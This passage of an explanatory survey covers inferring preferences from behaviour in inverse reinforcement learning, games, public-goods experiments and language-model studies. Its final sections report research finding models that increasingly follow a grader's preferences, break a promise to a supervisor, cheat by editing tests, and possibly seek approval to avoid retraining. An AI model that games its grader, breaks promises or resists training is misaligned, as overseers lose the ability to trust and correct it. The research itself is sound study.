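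Real experimenters can't change the environment this freely, so Amin and Singh also consider an experimenter who can only choose from a fixed list of environments, such as mazes with different walls. She picks whichever maze is guaranteed to rule out the largest volume of candidate rewards, observes the agent, and repeats. They prove that this greedy method needs only slightly more mazes than the best possible plan. In their simulations, one square of a 10-by-10 grid was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Even the best single-maze method had an average error above 5 on the square it got most wrong.

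If rewards can also depend on the action, shaping can make liking room B look the same as liking to arrive there. Cao and colleagues proved that a second discount factor can remove this ambiguity, and the two rooms show why. With a discount factor of 0.9, a potential of $\phi$ at B adds $0.9\phi$ to the reward for moving there and subtracts $\phi$ from the reward for leaving. With a discount factor of 0.5, a potential of $\psi$ adds $0.5\psi$ and subtracts $\psi$. The agent has only one reward function, so a change that leaves behaviour the same under both discount factors must satisfy $0.9\phi = 0.5\psi$ and $\phi = \psi$, which is possible only if both are zero. The only remaining ambiguity is a constant added to every reward. An experimenter can lower the effective discount factor by reducing the chance that play continues, which is easier than making someone less patient.

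In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned such results into conditions an observer can check, assuming maximum-entropy agents. Two discount factors are enough if and only if, for every way of valuing the states unequally, there is some state where one action leads to better states than another. The two rooms meet this condition because "stay" and "move" always lead to different rooms.

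Changing the transitions can also tell utilities apart, as the broken door showed, but only if the reward depends only on the state and action. If it can also depend on the state the agent reaches, no change to the doors will distinguish rewards that differ by shaping, and the observer needs to vary the discount factor instead.

Rolland and colleagues also prove that some rewards remain hidden however many environments the observer tries. This happens when the state includes something that develops by itself, such as the weather or the stock market. If nothing an agent does affects the weather or the value of its actions in each kind of weather, the observer cannot tell from its choices whether it loves or hates sunny days. For the same reason, the observer could not tell from Ann's play whether she liked Bob to cooperate. The observer can still predict the agent's behaviour as long as the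 agent cannot affect the weather, but cannot say how well off the agent is.

One remedy is to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features, so that only the weights need to be inferred. Another is to accept a reward that leads to the right behaviour in a new environment, even if it is not the true one. Rolland and colleagues give a condition under which any reward that fits the behaviour in two environments will do this in a third.

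### Changing the world and changing the rival

A firm deciding whether to enter a market has to consider how entry will affect its later opportunities and whether a rival will be there. Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, show that an observer inferring the firm's payoffs needs two kinds of variation, and that neither can replace the other. One is a change in the transitions, which alters how today's actions affect tomorrow's market, and the other is a change in the rival's policy, which alters how often the firm meets the rival in each state.

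Their smallest case has two states, such as low and high demand, and each firm either enters or stays out. The observed firm has eight payoffs, one for each combination of state, own action and rival's action, and the observer wants to learn all of them up to a constant. Liu and Lin assume the observer knows the discount factor and the distribution of the random shocks to the firm's choices. From each pairing of a transition law with a rival policy, the observer then learns two numbers, the firm's log odds of entering in each state.

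If the transition law never changes, the observer cannot determine one combination of payoffs because of shaping, no matter how many rival policies the firm faces. Varying the transition law is not enough if the rival has only two policies, because a different combination stays hidden no matter how many laws the observer tries.

Suppose the firm receives a bonus that depends on the rival's action but not on its own. At low demand, the firm gains 2 if the rival enters and loses 2 if the rival stays out. At high demand, it gains or loses 1. If the rival enters half the time in both states, the bonus averages zero in both. If the rival enters 60% of the time at low demand and 70% at high demand, the bonus averages 0.4 in both. In both cases, the bonus gives the firm no reason to prefer one state to the other, so it doesn't affect the firm's behaviour. But if the rival enters 70% of the time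 in both states, the bonus averages 0.8 at low demand and 0.4 at high demand. If the firm's actions can affect demand, it now has a reason to steer towards low demand, and the observer can detect the bonus.

Two transition laws and three rival policies give twelve numbers, which are enough to determine all eight payoffs up to a constant. With more rivals, the observer needs many more policies if the payoffs can depend on the rivals' actions in any way. For five rivals and enough states, the minimum is 33 policies. If each rival's presence simply adds to or subtracts from the payoff, the minimum falls to 7, and a single transition law can be enough.

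### Identified but badly measured

These counts give the number of different policies the observer needs, but not how different the policies must be. In principle, a rival that enters 50.0%, 50.1% and 50.2% of the time provides three policies as good as any other three. In practice, the firm's behaviour would barely change between them, and sampling error would hide the differences.

Liu and Lin prove a limit on how much an observer can learn from such data. If the policies become ten times more alike, the observer needs about a hundred times as much data to measure how a single rival affects the firm's payoff. When the effect of one rival depends on whether another is present, measuring that joint effect takes about ten thousand times as much data, because the rivals choose independently and the effect shows up only when both change their behaviour. More transition laws do not help. In simulations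 with one rival, the confidence intervals for payoffs that depended on the rival were twice as wide as for those that did not when the policies were widely spread, and 25 times as wide when the policies were twelve times closer together.

Liu and Lin then examined data on where American Airlines flew between 2016 and 2019, with Southwest as the rival. They divided 2,204 quarterly observations from 241 routes into six groups by period and distance to get variation in Southwest's behaviour. But Southwest was active in 95.4% of the observations, so its behaviour varied little. They tried five ways of dividing the data, and in three of them Southwest's behaviour differed between groups no more than chance would produce.

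The model had 48 payoffs when it placed no restriction on how Southwest affected American. The data identified 42 independent combinations of these payoffs, out of the 47 needed for complete identification. Some of the 42 depended on Southwest, but checking only for identification would not have shown how imprecisely they were measured. Even the best-measured one had a confidence interval 52.7 logit units wide. (A logit unit is a change of 1 in the log odds of an action.) American's observed behaviour covered a range of only 8.9 units, about the distance from a 1% chance of flying a route to a 99% chance. Narrowing the interval to that width would take roughly 35 times as much information.

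The true situation is probably worse, because the groups also differed in fuel prices and types of routes, so American's payoffs may not have been the same in all of them. Liu and Lin therefore present the exercise as a check on what the data could show, not as an estimate of how Southwest affected American's profits.

### Choosing the next test

An observer who is also a player can create variation by changing her own strategy, rather than relying on historical variation as in the airline data. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies a leader who commits to a strategy, sees how a follower responds, and wants to learn his payoffs so she can choose a better strategy. The follower uses logit choice, and his payoffs are a weighted sum of known features.

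The leader only needs an estimate that leads her to a strategy nearly as good as the one she would choose if she knew the exact payoffs. Bergerault and colleagues call this strategic identifiability, and they measure failure by how much the leader loses by acting on the estimate.

Even this weaker goal can be impossible if she never changes her strategy. Suppose a ranger patrols the north of a park on a random half of the days and the south on the other half, and a poacher goes to each area half the time. He may like the two areas equally and fear the ranger, or like them equally and not care about her. The ranger could watch him for years without finding out which. The difference matters if she wants to protect the north, because a permanent patrol there would drive away a frightened poacher but be wasted on an unafraid one. If she instead patrolled the north on 80% of days and never varied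 that, she still might not be able to tell, because a frightened poacher who prefers the north could behave like an unafraid one who does not.

Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games this problem arises whichever fixed strategy the leader uses. Even with unlimited data, no method of analysing the responses can guarantee a loss below a certain positive amount with probability above one half.

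Their algorithm chooses the strategies instead. It begins with a warm-up, in which the leader uses a planned mixture of strategies that together reveal something about every feature that can affect the follower's choices. After that, it repeats three steps:

1. Find the weights that make the follower's responses so far most likely.
2. Choose the strategy whose response should tell the leader most about what is still uncertain, if those weights are right.
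3. Observe one response and add it to the data.

After $K$ of these rounds, the leader's loss is at most on the order of $1/\sqrt{K}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so quadrupling the number of rounds roughly halves this bound. Bergerault and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case. The guarantee requires a warm-up whose length grows exponentially with the follower's precision and the possible size of his payoffs. A very precise follower rarely takes his worse options, so his choices reveal little about how much worse they are.

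They tested the algorithm on a simulation of Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, based on recorded movements of elephants. The rangers chose among 23 patrols and the poachers among 23 places. Simulated poachers valued a place more if it had more animals and less if a patrol covered it. The algorithm matched or beat the alternatives, which included choosing patrols at random and learning from rangers who had already solved the game. On the task it was trained for, its lead over the best of these was small. It did clearly better when the rangers' priorities changed and they had to plan new patrols from the same estimate of the poachers' payoffs. Varied tests should help in that case, because a ranger who has watched poachers respond to only one patrol knows little about how they would respond to the others. The warm-up made little difference here.

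### Paying agents who are still learning

A principal who is not a player can change the game by paying the players. If a dollar adds the same amount to Ann's utility whatever else happens, the payments also let the observer measure her other utilities in dollars.

The obvious method is to raise the payment for an action until the agent switches to it, but this fails when agents are still learning, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*. If Ann gains 1.5 dollars on average by defecting, she should switch when the payment for cooperating passes 1.5 dollars, but if she is still learning, she may respond to past payments as well as the current one. The paper's authors assume only that each agent is a no-regret learner, meaning that in the long run its average earnings are at least about as high as it would have got by always playing any single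 action. An agent that has done much better so far than any single action would have done can behave in any way for a long time and still satisfy this assumption.

In their solution, the principal tries to minimise the agent's total reward, including payments, while the agent tries to maximise it. In Ann's case, the principal raises the payment for cooperating when Ann has been defecting and lowers it when she has been cooperating. At the only equilibrium, the payments exactly cancel Ann's preferences, so she is indifferent between the two actions. Ann's choices may never settle down, but the principal can still learn how strongly Ann prefers defecting, because the average payment approaches 1.5 dollars more for cooperating than for defecting.

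With several agents, the principal also sends each one signals, which let her study them separately. The number of rounds she needs to learn all their utilities to within $\varepsilon$ is polynomial in the size of the game and proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. The total cost grows in proportion to the number of rounds. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues cite results showing that a principal who can only change her own strategy, and cannot pay, may be unable to learn such agents' utilities without knowing how the agents learn.

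Payments are also limited, because they show how much Ann gains by defecting for each thing Bob might do, but not how much she likes what Bob does. The second Ann from earlier, who valued every outcome in which Bob defected at 10 more than the selfish Ann did, would require the same payments. The principal could therefore predict what either Ann would do, and steer her towards an outcome the principal preferred, without knowing whether the game was a Prisoner's Dilemma.

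### When the utilities change with the situation

All these methods attribute differences in behaviour to differences in the situation, so they assume that the agent's utilities stay the same. Liu and Lin formally assume that the utilities, the discount factor and the distribution of shocks all stay the same, and remark that each measurement would otherwise be a separate game. Cao and colleagues trace the interest in payoffs partly to the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when policy does. Payoffs are useful for predicting the effects of a new policy only if they are more stable than the rules.

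The function that governs behaviour has to stay fixed as the situation changes, and it may not be the agent's true utility function. The owner in the earlier duopoly always wanted profit, but her firm acted as if a unit cost 3.6 while it had a rival, and as if it cost 6 once she had rewritten the contract. An observer who combined the two periods would find no single cost that fitted both. Conversely, a club member who follows the club's rule in every test gives consistent results, but they describe the club's payoffs rather than hers.

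Agents may also change their behaviour because they are being tested, like the firm that pretended to have a unit cost of 2. Bergerault and colleagues assume that the follower responds to each strategy according to his real payoffs. But a poacher who realised that the rangers were studying him could do better by pretending not to fear them for a while, if that persuaded them to patrol somewhere else.

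An incentive can change the motive it is supposed to measure. Suppose Ann gains 1.5 dollars on average by defecting, but gets satisfaction worth 2 dollars from cooperating when nobody pays her to. Without payment, she cooperates. If a principal offers her 1 dollar for cooperating and the satisfaction disappears, defecting becomes better by 0.5 dollars and she stops cooperating. Under the method of Zhang and colleagues, the principal would end up paying her 1.5 dollars and conclude that she prefers defecting by that amount. That is true only when she is paid, since without payment she prefers cooperating by 0.5 dollars. Their model cannot represent this change because it simply adds the payment to her utility.

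If two situations are enough to determine the utilities, the observer can check them against a third. But Liu and Lin point out that a contradiction does not show whether the utilities changed or the behavioural model was wrong from the start. It also helps to restore the original situation at the end. If Ann cooperated 30% of the time before the payments and cooperates 10% of the time after they stop, something about her has changed, and the observer should not combine the results as if it hadn't. If she goes back to 30%, her utilities may still have been different while the payments lasted.

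## Experiments on people and language models

Doubling what Bob received separated kind players from careless ones because a selfish player had no reason to react to it. Experimenters similarly change a feature of the situation that matters under one explanation of a real subject's behaviour but not under another. The results are harder to interpret than Ann's because a real subject may have several motives and may have misunderstood the instructions.

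### One offer with four alternatives

Weibull's doubts about treating money as utility drew partly on ultimatum games in which responders seemed to care about what else the proposer could have offered. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, compared four such games. In each, the proposer chose between two ways of dividing 10 points. One was always 8 points for the proposer and 2 for the responder, while the other differed from game to game. If the responder rejected the offer, both players got nothing. The 45 responders played all four games and rejected the 8/2 offer at very different rates:

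| What the proposer could have offered instead | Responders who rejected 8/2 |
|---|---|
| 5 points each | 44% |
| 2 for the proposer, 8 for the responder | 27% |
| Nothing else (both offers were 8/2) | 18% |
| 10 for the proposer, 0 for the responder | 9% |

A responder who cares only about the final division of points faces the same choice in every game: 2 points for herself and 8 for the proposer, or nothing for either. If she is selfish or altruistic, she accepts. If she has Fehr and Schmidt's dislike of inequality, she rejects in all four games when her $a$ is above 1/3, because her utility from accepting, $2 - 6a$, is then negative. Logit errors can't explain the differences either, since the two options differ in utility by the same amount in each game, so she should make mistakes equally often. The results rule out every utility function that depends only on the final division of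 money, at least as a complete account of what responders want.

The results also don't fit a responder who cared only about the proposer's intentions. When the proposer had no choice, there was no bad intention to punish, but 18% still rejected the offer. Some of these rejections may have been mistakes, though rejections were only half as common when 8/2 was the more generous of the two possible offers. Responders as a group seem to dislike both unequal outcomes and unfair treatment.

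An observer can still assign utilities to these responders by treating "2 points when the proposer could have given 5" as a different outcome from "2 points when the proposer could have given none". Sen's polite guest required the same sort of redescription. It is reasonable here because the experimenter controls which offers are available, and the new description predicts how responders will react to other alternatives.

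### First and second movers

A player who moves first in a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma has to guess what the other player will do, unlike a responder in the ultimatum game. An observer who doesn't know what she expects can therefore infer the wrong utilities from her move.

Suppose Ann moves first and thinks there is a probability $q$ that Bob will answer cooperation with cooperation. She is sure that he will answer defection with defection. A selfish Ann expects $3q$ dollars from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so she cooperates if $q$ is above 1/3. The inequality-averse Ann from earlier loses 2.5 if Bob exploits her, so she cooperates only if

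$$3q - 2.5(1-q) > 1$$

which means $q$ above 7/11, or about 64%. At even odds, the selfish Ann cooperates and the inequality-averse Ann defects. An observer who took first moves as a sign of kindness would get the two backwards. Their second moves would correct the mistake, because only the inequality-averse Ann cooperates with someone who has already cooperated.

Miettinen, Kosfeld and colleagues recorded participants' beliefs as well as their moves in both roles. They compared six utility functions, which differed clearly in how much of the behaviour they explained, even after a penalty for free parameters.

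The best utility function accounted for about 80% of behaviour. However, a first move and two possible responses make only eight patterns of play, so a flexible function can fit many people without revealing much about them. The comparison between functions is more informative than the 80% figure, but it also relies on people's stated beliefs. These were fairly accurate on average, but people do not always act on the beliefs they report.

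### Giving that benefits nobody

Neither experiment was designed to measure confusion. One way to measure it is to remove everyone who could benefit from a player's kindness. Suppose people play Ann and Bob's dilemma against a computer program that cooperates half the time, and nobody receives the program's winnings. The selfish players with a precision of 0.56 would still cooperate 30% of the time, but the kinder players with a precision of 2 would drop from 30% to about 5%, because their cooperation would no longer benefit anyone else.

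Economists have mostly run this test on public goods games, which extend the dilemma to a group. In *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, Andreoni (1995) put students in groups of five and gave each student 60 tokens per round. Each token a student kept earned that student one cent. Each token given to the group earned all five members half a cent each, so it cost the giver half a cent but produced two and a half cents in total. Keeping everything is the dominant strategy, so a confused student can only err by giving too much, and an observer can mistake that error for kindness.

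Andreoni removed most of the reason for kindness by paying 40 of the students according to their rank. The student with the highest token earnings in each group got 95 cents and the lowest got 65. Giving still lowered a student's own rank, but it could no longer increase the group's total pay. Another 40 students played the ordinary game. The last 40 also played for ordinary pay but learned their rank after each round, to check whether that information alone affected behaviour. Everyone played ten rounds, in a new group each time.

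| Condition | Tokens given | Students who gave something in an average round |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pay | 44% | 72% |
| Ordinary pay, told their rank | 23% | 57% |
| Paid by rank | 13% | 26% |

Andreoni counted giving under rank pay as confusion, and the difference between the two lower rows as kindness. The difference between the two upper rows could be due to either. Kindness explained between 43% and 67% of the decisions to give something, which Andreoni summarised as about half. Confusion explained 81% of these decisions in the first round and 14% in the last.

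The range is wider if we count tokens instead of decisions. Players gave 44% of their tokens in the ordinary game. Of those 44 percentage points, about 10 are clearly kindness on Andreoni's definition, 13 are confusion, and 21 could be either, so kindness could account for anywhere from 23% to 72% of the giving. The classification is also imperfect. One student on rank pay understood the game and gave everything away in the later rounds to let others have a chance, but this counted as confusion.

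Houser and Kurzban (2002), in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, tried to measure the share of giving that comes from confusion by replacing the other players with computers. Twenty students played in groups of four people, and 32 others each played with three computers. Those 32 knew that their partners were computers, that nothing they did would affect the computers' contributions, and how much the computers would give in the coming round. They gave 28.6% of their tokens, compared with 52.8% for students who played with people. If giving in the computer games measures confusion, confusion accounts for 54% of the giving in the ordinary game.

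This assumes that people are equally confused in both conditions. Houser and Kurzban thought the incentives might be clearer with computers, which would make 54% too low. The figure would be too high if some students gave in order to save the experimenter money or to avoid looking greedy. But Andreoni's quite different method also put confusion at around half, so neither figure is likely to be only an artefact of the experiment's design.

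### Why giving declines

In most of these experiments, people give less as the rounds go on. Andreoni suspected that kind players were giving up on groups that did not return their kindness. Houser and Kurzban found that giving fell from 46% to 14% when people played with computers, but only from 62% to 51% when they played with other people. They concluded that the whole decline happened because players became less confused. If so, the part of giving that depends on human partners grew from 16 to 37 percentage points. But only five groups played with other people, so that growth could easily be due to chance.

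Later work has not settled the question. Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2008), in a comment with the same title as Houser and Kurzban's paper, kept players confused by withholding the information they needed to understand the game. Learning in this state explained 41% of the change in giving, which the comment gives as a lower bound. *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012) also restricted players' information, but found that simple learning could not produce the pattern economists usually attribute to people who give only if others do.

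In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) separately varied whether 616 participants could see their own earnings and whether they could see their partners' contributions. Giving fell most when people could see their earnings, whether or not they could also see their partners' contributions. More than half of the participants said they were trying to make as much money as possible for themselves. In *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and West reached a similar conclusion from 237 published games. This is substantial evidence that learning matters, though much of it comes from one group of researchers with a firm view on the subject.

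### Matching the contributions of a machine

Many economists had attributed giving to a preference for fairness. Their evidence came from the strategy method, in which each person states in advance how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the others. Most people say they would give more if the others gave more, and economists call them conditional cooperators. People who dislike inequality would behave in roughly the same way.

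In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) had people play a public-goods game with computers and found the same types of player as in games with people. About 50% were conditional cooperators, according to *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games*, a similar share to that in games with people. Those who misunderstood how to maximise their income cooperated more. Passing the usual comprehension questions did not guarantee that a person had understood the game.

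The experiment had only 72 participants. *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022) repeated the test on 845 people in Lausanne, who each completed the strategy method with human partners and with computers that gave random amounts. On average, participants gave 34% of their money to groups of people and 30% to groups of computers.

| Behaviour | With people | With computers |
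|---|---|---|
| Gave more when partners gave more | 76% | 69% |
| Never gave anything | 10% | 17% |

A fair-minded person who understood the game should cooperate conditionally with people and give nothing to computers, but only 7% of participants did this. Another 9% gave nothing to either, and 65% cooperated conditionally with both. The result did not depend on whether participants played with people or computers first. Even when every answer was already set to zero, 70% of participants changed some of them to give money to computers.

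These numbers weaken the case for inferring a dislike of inequality directly from people's answers. But more than 7% of people may care about others, because someone who is both kind and confused would give to people and computers alike. Of those who cooperated with people, only 24% gave identical answers for computers, so most of them distinguished between the two in some way. Some participants may also have repeated their answers because they completed nearly the same form twice.

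### Confusion or social habit

A common reply is that people bring social habits into the laboratory. Someone who has learned to match what others do may keep doing so when the others are machines. On this view, people who give to a computer are applying a habit outside its usual setting, and they may fully understand the payments.

The Lausanne study accepts that this is possible, but points out that the same habit could make people give when they play with strangers they will never meet again. If so, giving to strangers doesn't show concern for them either. The reply therefore explains how players could give without being confused, but it doesn't justify inferring their preferences from their giving. A person who gives out of habit is like the club member, whose choices maximise something she may not value.

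The habit and confusion explanations predict different behaviour when people learn more about the game. In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained participants more thoroughly and required them to answer a quiz correctly before starting. Participants then gave significantly more to people than to computers, and the mix of player types differed too. Wang and colleagues concluded that social preferences drive giving to people, and that social norms may be the main reason for giving to computers.

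Critics doubted that the training had worked. Wang and colleagues had asked participants how much a self-interested player should give if the others gave 30 units in total, and at most 4% got it wrong. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) noted in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* that 74% of participants in one of the two studies failed a different question, taken from the 2016 experiment, about whether the amount that maximises a player's earnings depends on what the others give (it does not). A person may work out the right answer for one case and still believe that giving more will lead others to give more in the same round.

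Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) objected in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior* that the experiment had no comparison group with ordinary training, so nobody could tell what the extra training had changed. They also thought that substantial giving to computers was hard to reconcile with the claim that confusion was gone. Wang and colleagues answered in *Reply to Strømland et al.* and *Reply to Fosgaard and Wengström* that experimenters should minimise confusion instead of using it to explain cooperation.

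In a more direct test, reported in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023) told some participants, but not others, which strategies would maximise their own income and the group's income. They found no significant difference between the two groups in how much people gave or expected others to give. This is probably the best evidence against confusion as the main explanation for giving, because a player who gave only by mistake should have stopped once told the strategies. The evidence is weaker if participants ignored or did not believe the information.

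Another result fits neither altruism nor careless selfishness very well. In *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* (2024), people who made a single decision did not give more when the public good paid more per unit. An altruist should give more because each unit does more good, and a careless selfish player under logit choice should give more because giving costs less. Someone who follows a rule such as "give half" need not react. But Andreoni cites earlier repeated games in which people did give more when the return was higher, so not everyone can be following such a rule. Only 2.8% of the participants in the 2024 study said they had not fully understood the task, which is hard to take at face value given the earlier figure of 74%.

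Overall, people give more when other people benefit, so some of the giving is social. The increase ranges from 4 percentage points in Lausanne to 24 in Houser and Kurzban's experiment. An observer who fitted a utility function to the ordinary game alone would attribute the rest of the giving to generosity too.

### Asking a language model and watching it play

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, are convenient subjects because an experimenter can put the same model in thousands of situations and start each one with no memory of the others. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tested whether the preferences that models express in standard choice tasks predict how they play games. They used three models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B) and three social dilemmas. In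 each round, the model and its partner both chose a number from 0 to 10:

- **Public goods game:** The number is how many tokens to contribute. Contributing costs the player money but increases the total.
- **Collective-risk dilemma:** The number is again a contribution. If the two contributions fall short of a threshold, both players may lose part of what they kept.
- **Common-pool resource dilemma:** The number is how much effort to put into exploiting a shared stock, which collapses if the players take too much.

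Choices also changed an environmental score, which earned nobody any money. The model's partner was a simple program that followed a fixed rule, such as copying the model's last move. The instructions included this rule, so if the model believed them, the researchers did not have to guess what it expected its partner to do.

Their Preference-Behavior Model describes each language model by a utility function and a set of possible errors. If $X$ is the model's money, $Y$ its partner's money and $E$ the environmental score, its utility is

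$$U = \frac{\theta_{env}E + \theta_m(1-\theta_a)X + \theta_m\theta_a Y - \theta_{eq}|X-Y|}{10}$$

The weights $\theta_m$, $|\theta_{eq}|$ and $\theta_{env}$ add up to 1, which fixes the unit of utility and so makes precision meaningful. The share $\theta_a$ measures altruism. Suppose a model's utility depends only on the money it and its partner receive, and that for each token it contributes, it gets back half a token and its partner gets one. It should contribute if $\theta_a$ is above 1/3.

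The choice rule starts from logit choice. It also allows the model to discount later rounds, to favour its previous action, to look only one step ahead with probability $\omega$, and to pick one of the eleven numbers at random with probability $\epsilon$:

$$\Pr(\text{action}) = (1-\epsilon)\big[(1-\omega)\,p_{\text{full}} + \omega\,p_{\text{one}}\big] + \frac{\epsilon}{11}$$

Here $p_{\text{full}}$ is the logit probability for a player who considers all remaining rounds, and $p_{\text{one}}$ is the logit probability for one who considers only the current round. Abels and colleagues estimated the utilities and the errors together from 500 scenarios per game. They ran 100 of these ten times each, because variation between runs of the same scenario helps to show how noisy the choices are.

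They also gave the models 15 choice tasks, ten established in research on people and five new. In these tasks a model might divide money between itself and someone else, or choose between keeping money and retiring carbon permits. With no instructions about what to value, all three models seemed generous. They weighted their own money and the other party's about equally, and put a high weight on the environment. In the games, their altruism was close to zero and their environmental weights were much lower.

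In the example above, a money-minded model would contribute everything if it had the altruism inferred from the choice tasks, but nothing if it had the altruism inferred from the games. Abels and colleagues checked whether poor planning caused this gap by looking at final rounds, where there is nothing left to plan. All three models still earned more for themselves in every game than their answers in the choice tasks predicted.

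### Models with assigned preferences

Abels and colleagues then told the models what to value. They wrote 24 profiles in ordinary language, such as one that cared only about its own money and one that cared equally about its own and others'. All but one of the profiles corresponded to definite weights in the utility function. (The remaining profile valued nothing.) The estimates broadly followed the instructions, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92 in the games and 0.83 in the choice tasks. The extreme profiles show where they diverged:

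| Instructed weight | Average estimate from games | Average estimate from choice tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Altruism 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Money 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Environment 1 | 0.88, 0.99 and 0.42 | 0.95 |

The three figures for the environment come from the public goods, collective-risk and common-pool games. In the common-pool game, either the models followed this instruction poorly or the method could not detect when they did. Taking less from the stock in that game can protect both the environment and a player's own earnings, so the two motives are harder to separate. Intermediate profiles were also harder to tell apart, with instructed money weights of 1/3 and 1/2 producing average estimates of 0.47 and 0.48 in the games.

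The joint model predicted choices in scenarios not used to fit it more accurately than any of the simpler versions, including one that kept the instructed preferences and estimated only the errors, and one that estimated preferences while assuming almost perfect play. With no new data, a model fitted to one game usually predicted choices in another at least as accurately as a perfect planner with the instructed preferences would. Models fitted to the collective-risk dilemma did this best. Predictions of the overall results for money and the environment were less consistent, particularly when a model fitted to the common-pool game was applied to the public goods game.

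This is better evidence than a good fit to a single game, but it does not show that the utilities alone carried over. Abels and colleagues transferred the error parameters along with the preferences, so a language model that was repetitive or noisy in the same way in both games would also have been easier to predict. They acknowledge that estimating preferences and errors jointly does not guarantee a unique split between them. They also used only one wording for each game and profile, and their games were short and had disclosed partners, which removed most of the difficulty of guessing what others will do.

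An assigned profile also may not be the model's true utility. A model told to care only about the environment, much like the club member or the manager on a sales contract, acts on payoffs that someone else supplied and that a new instruction would replace. Because the profile is known, behavioural payoffs can be checked against it, and the estimates show how closely the model's choices match it.

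Removing the profile does not necessarily reveal what the model values either. Without instructions, the models acted generously in one setting and selfishly in another. They might have treated the games as contests to win and the choice tasks as tests of consideration, in which case neither set of answers would be more genuine. The tokens also had no use to the models outside the exercise. If a model has values of its own, they may concern something else, such as following instructions well, which no weight in the utility function represents.

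### Teaching a model that its grader disagrees

Reinforcement learning may give a language model another motive. An automated grader scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The model may learn to do what its users or developers want, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two kinds of model act alike as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

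In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the motives by changing what models believed. They trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described what different parties preferred. They did not state the grader's wishes in the instructions because capable models often recognise such statements as a test and act on what they think the tester wants. The documents did not show any AI acting on those preferences, so the model had no behaviour to copy.

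An early version described the wishes of only one party, and it failed. A model that learned that the grader liked a certain style of code might conclude that users liked it too, and adopt it for their sake. The final method therefore trains two copies of each model on opposite stories. In one, the grader prefers style $f$ and the developers prefer the alternative. In the other, the preferences are reversed. If $R$ is how often a copy uses style $f$, the measure is

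$$R(\text{grader wants } f) - R(\text{developers want } f)$$

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference. For most comparisons the researchers used log odds instead of plain rates, because plain rates can hide the effect when a style is already very common or very rare. They chose matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks, so that neither option was better in itself.

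To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one each to please the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks. They attribute this to weak training and to the original model's own leaning towards the grader. That explanation is plausible, but the check was not a complete success.

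They then examined four stages of a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's preferences influenced the model more as training progressed, while its behaviour in conflicts between the other parties changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later versions had simply become more responsive to the documents in general. The increase was clear in some sets of tasks and uncertain in others.

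In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking that promise. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other had learned that the grader rewarded honesty and that the leadership wanted tasks finished.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap in log odds |
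|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

An observer who saw only the late copy that broke its promise 9% of the time might have concluded that it valued honesty. The other copy came from the same model but had learned different things about the grader and the leadership, so most of that honesty seems to have depended on those beliefs. A test in which the model could falsify a report showed a similar pattern.

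Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks in a way that led them to cheat by editing the tests. On short programming tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood had independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b had come to pursue reward more strongly.

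The method assumes that the documents change only the beliefs they are meant to change. In the promise test, both early copies broke their promises much less often than the model had before it read any documents, probably because the documents drew attention to honesty. Højmark and colleagues did not compare the models broadly on unrelated tasks before and after they read the documents. Models also failed to recall the documents in some settings, so a small gap could mean either that a model does not care about the grader or that the documents did not change its beliefs. The evidence that the tendency grows comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. A more capable model might also notice that someone had altered its beliefs.

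Even a large gap does not establish the model's true utilities. A model might want the grader's approval for its own sake, or it might seek approval to prevent further training from changing some other goal. Højmark and colleagues do not try to distinguish the two, because both lead a model to follow the grader while the grader has power over it. Teaching one copy that the grader's scores will affect its future training, and the other that they will not, might help to distinguish them. A model that was protecting another goal should follow the grader only in the first case, while a model that wanted approval for its own sake should follow it in both.
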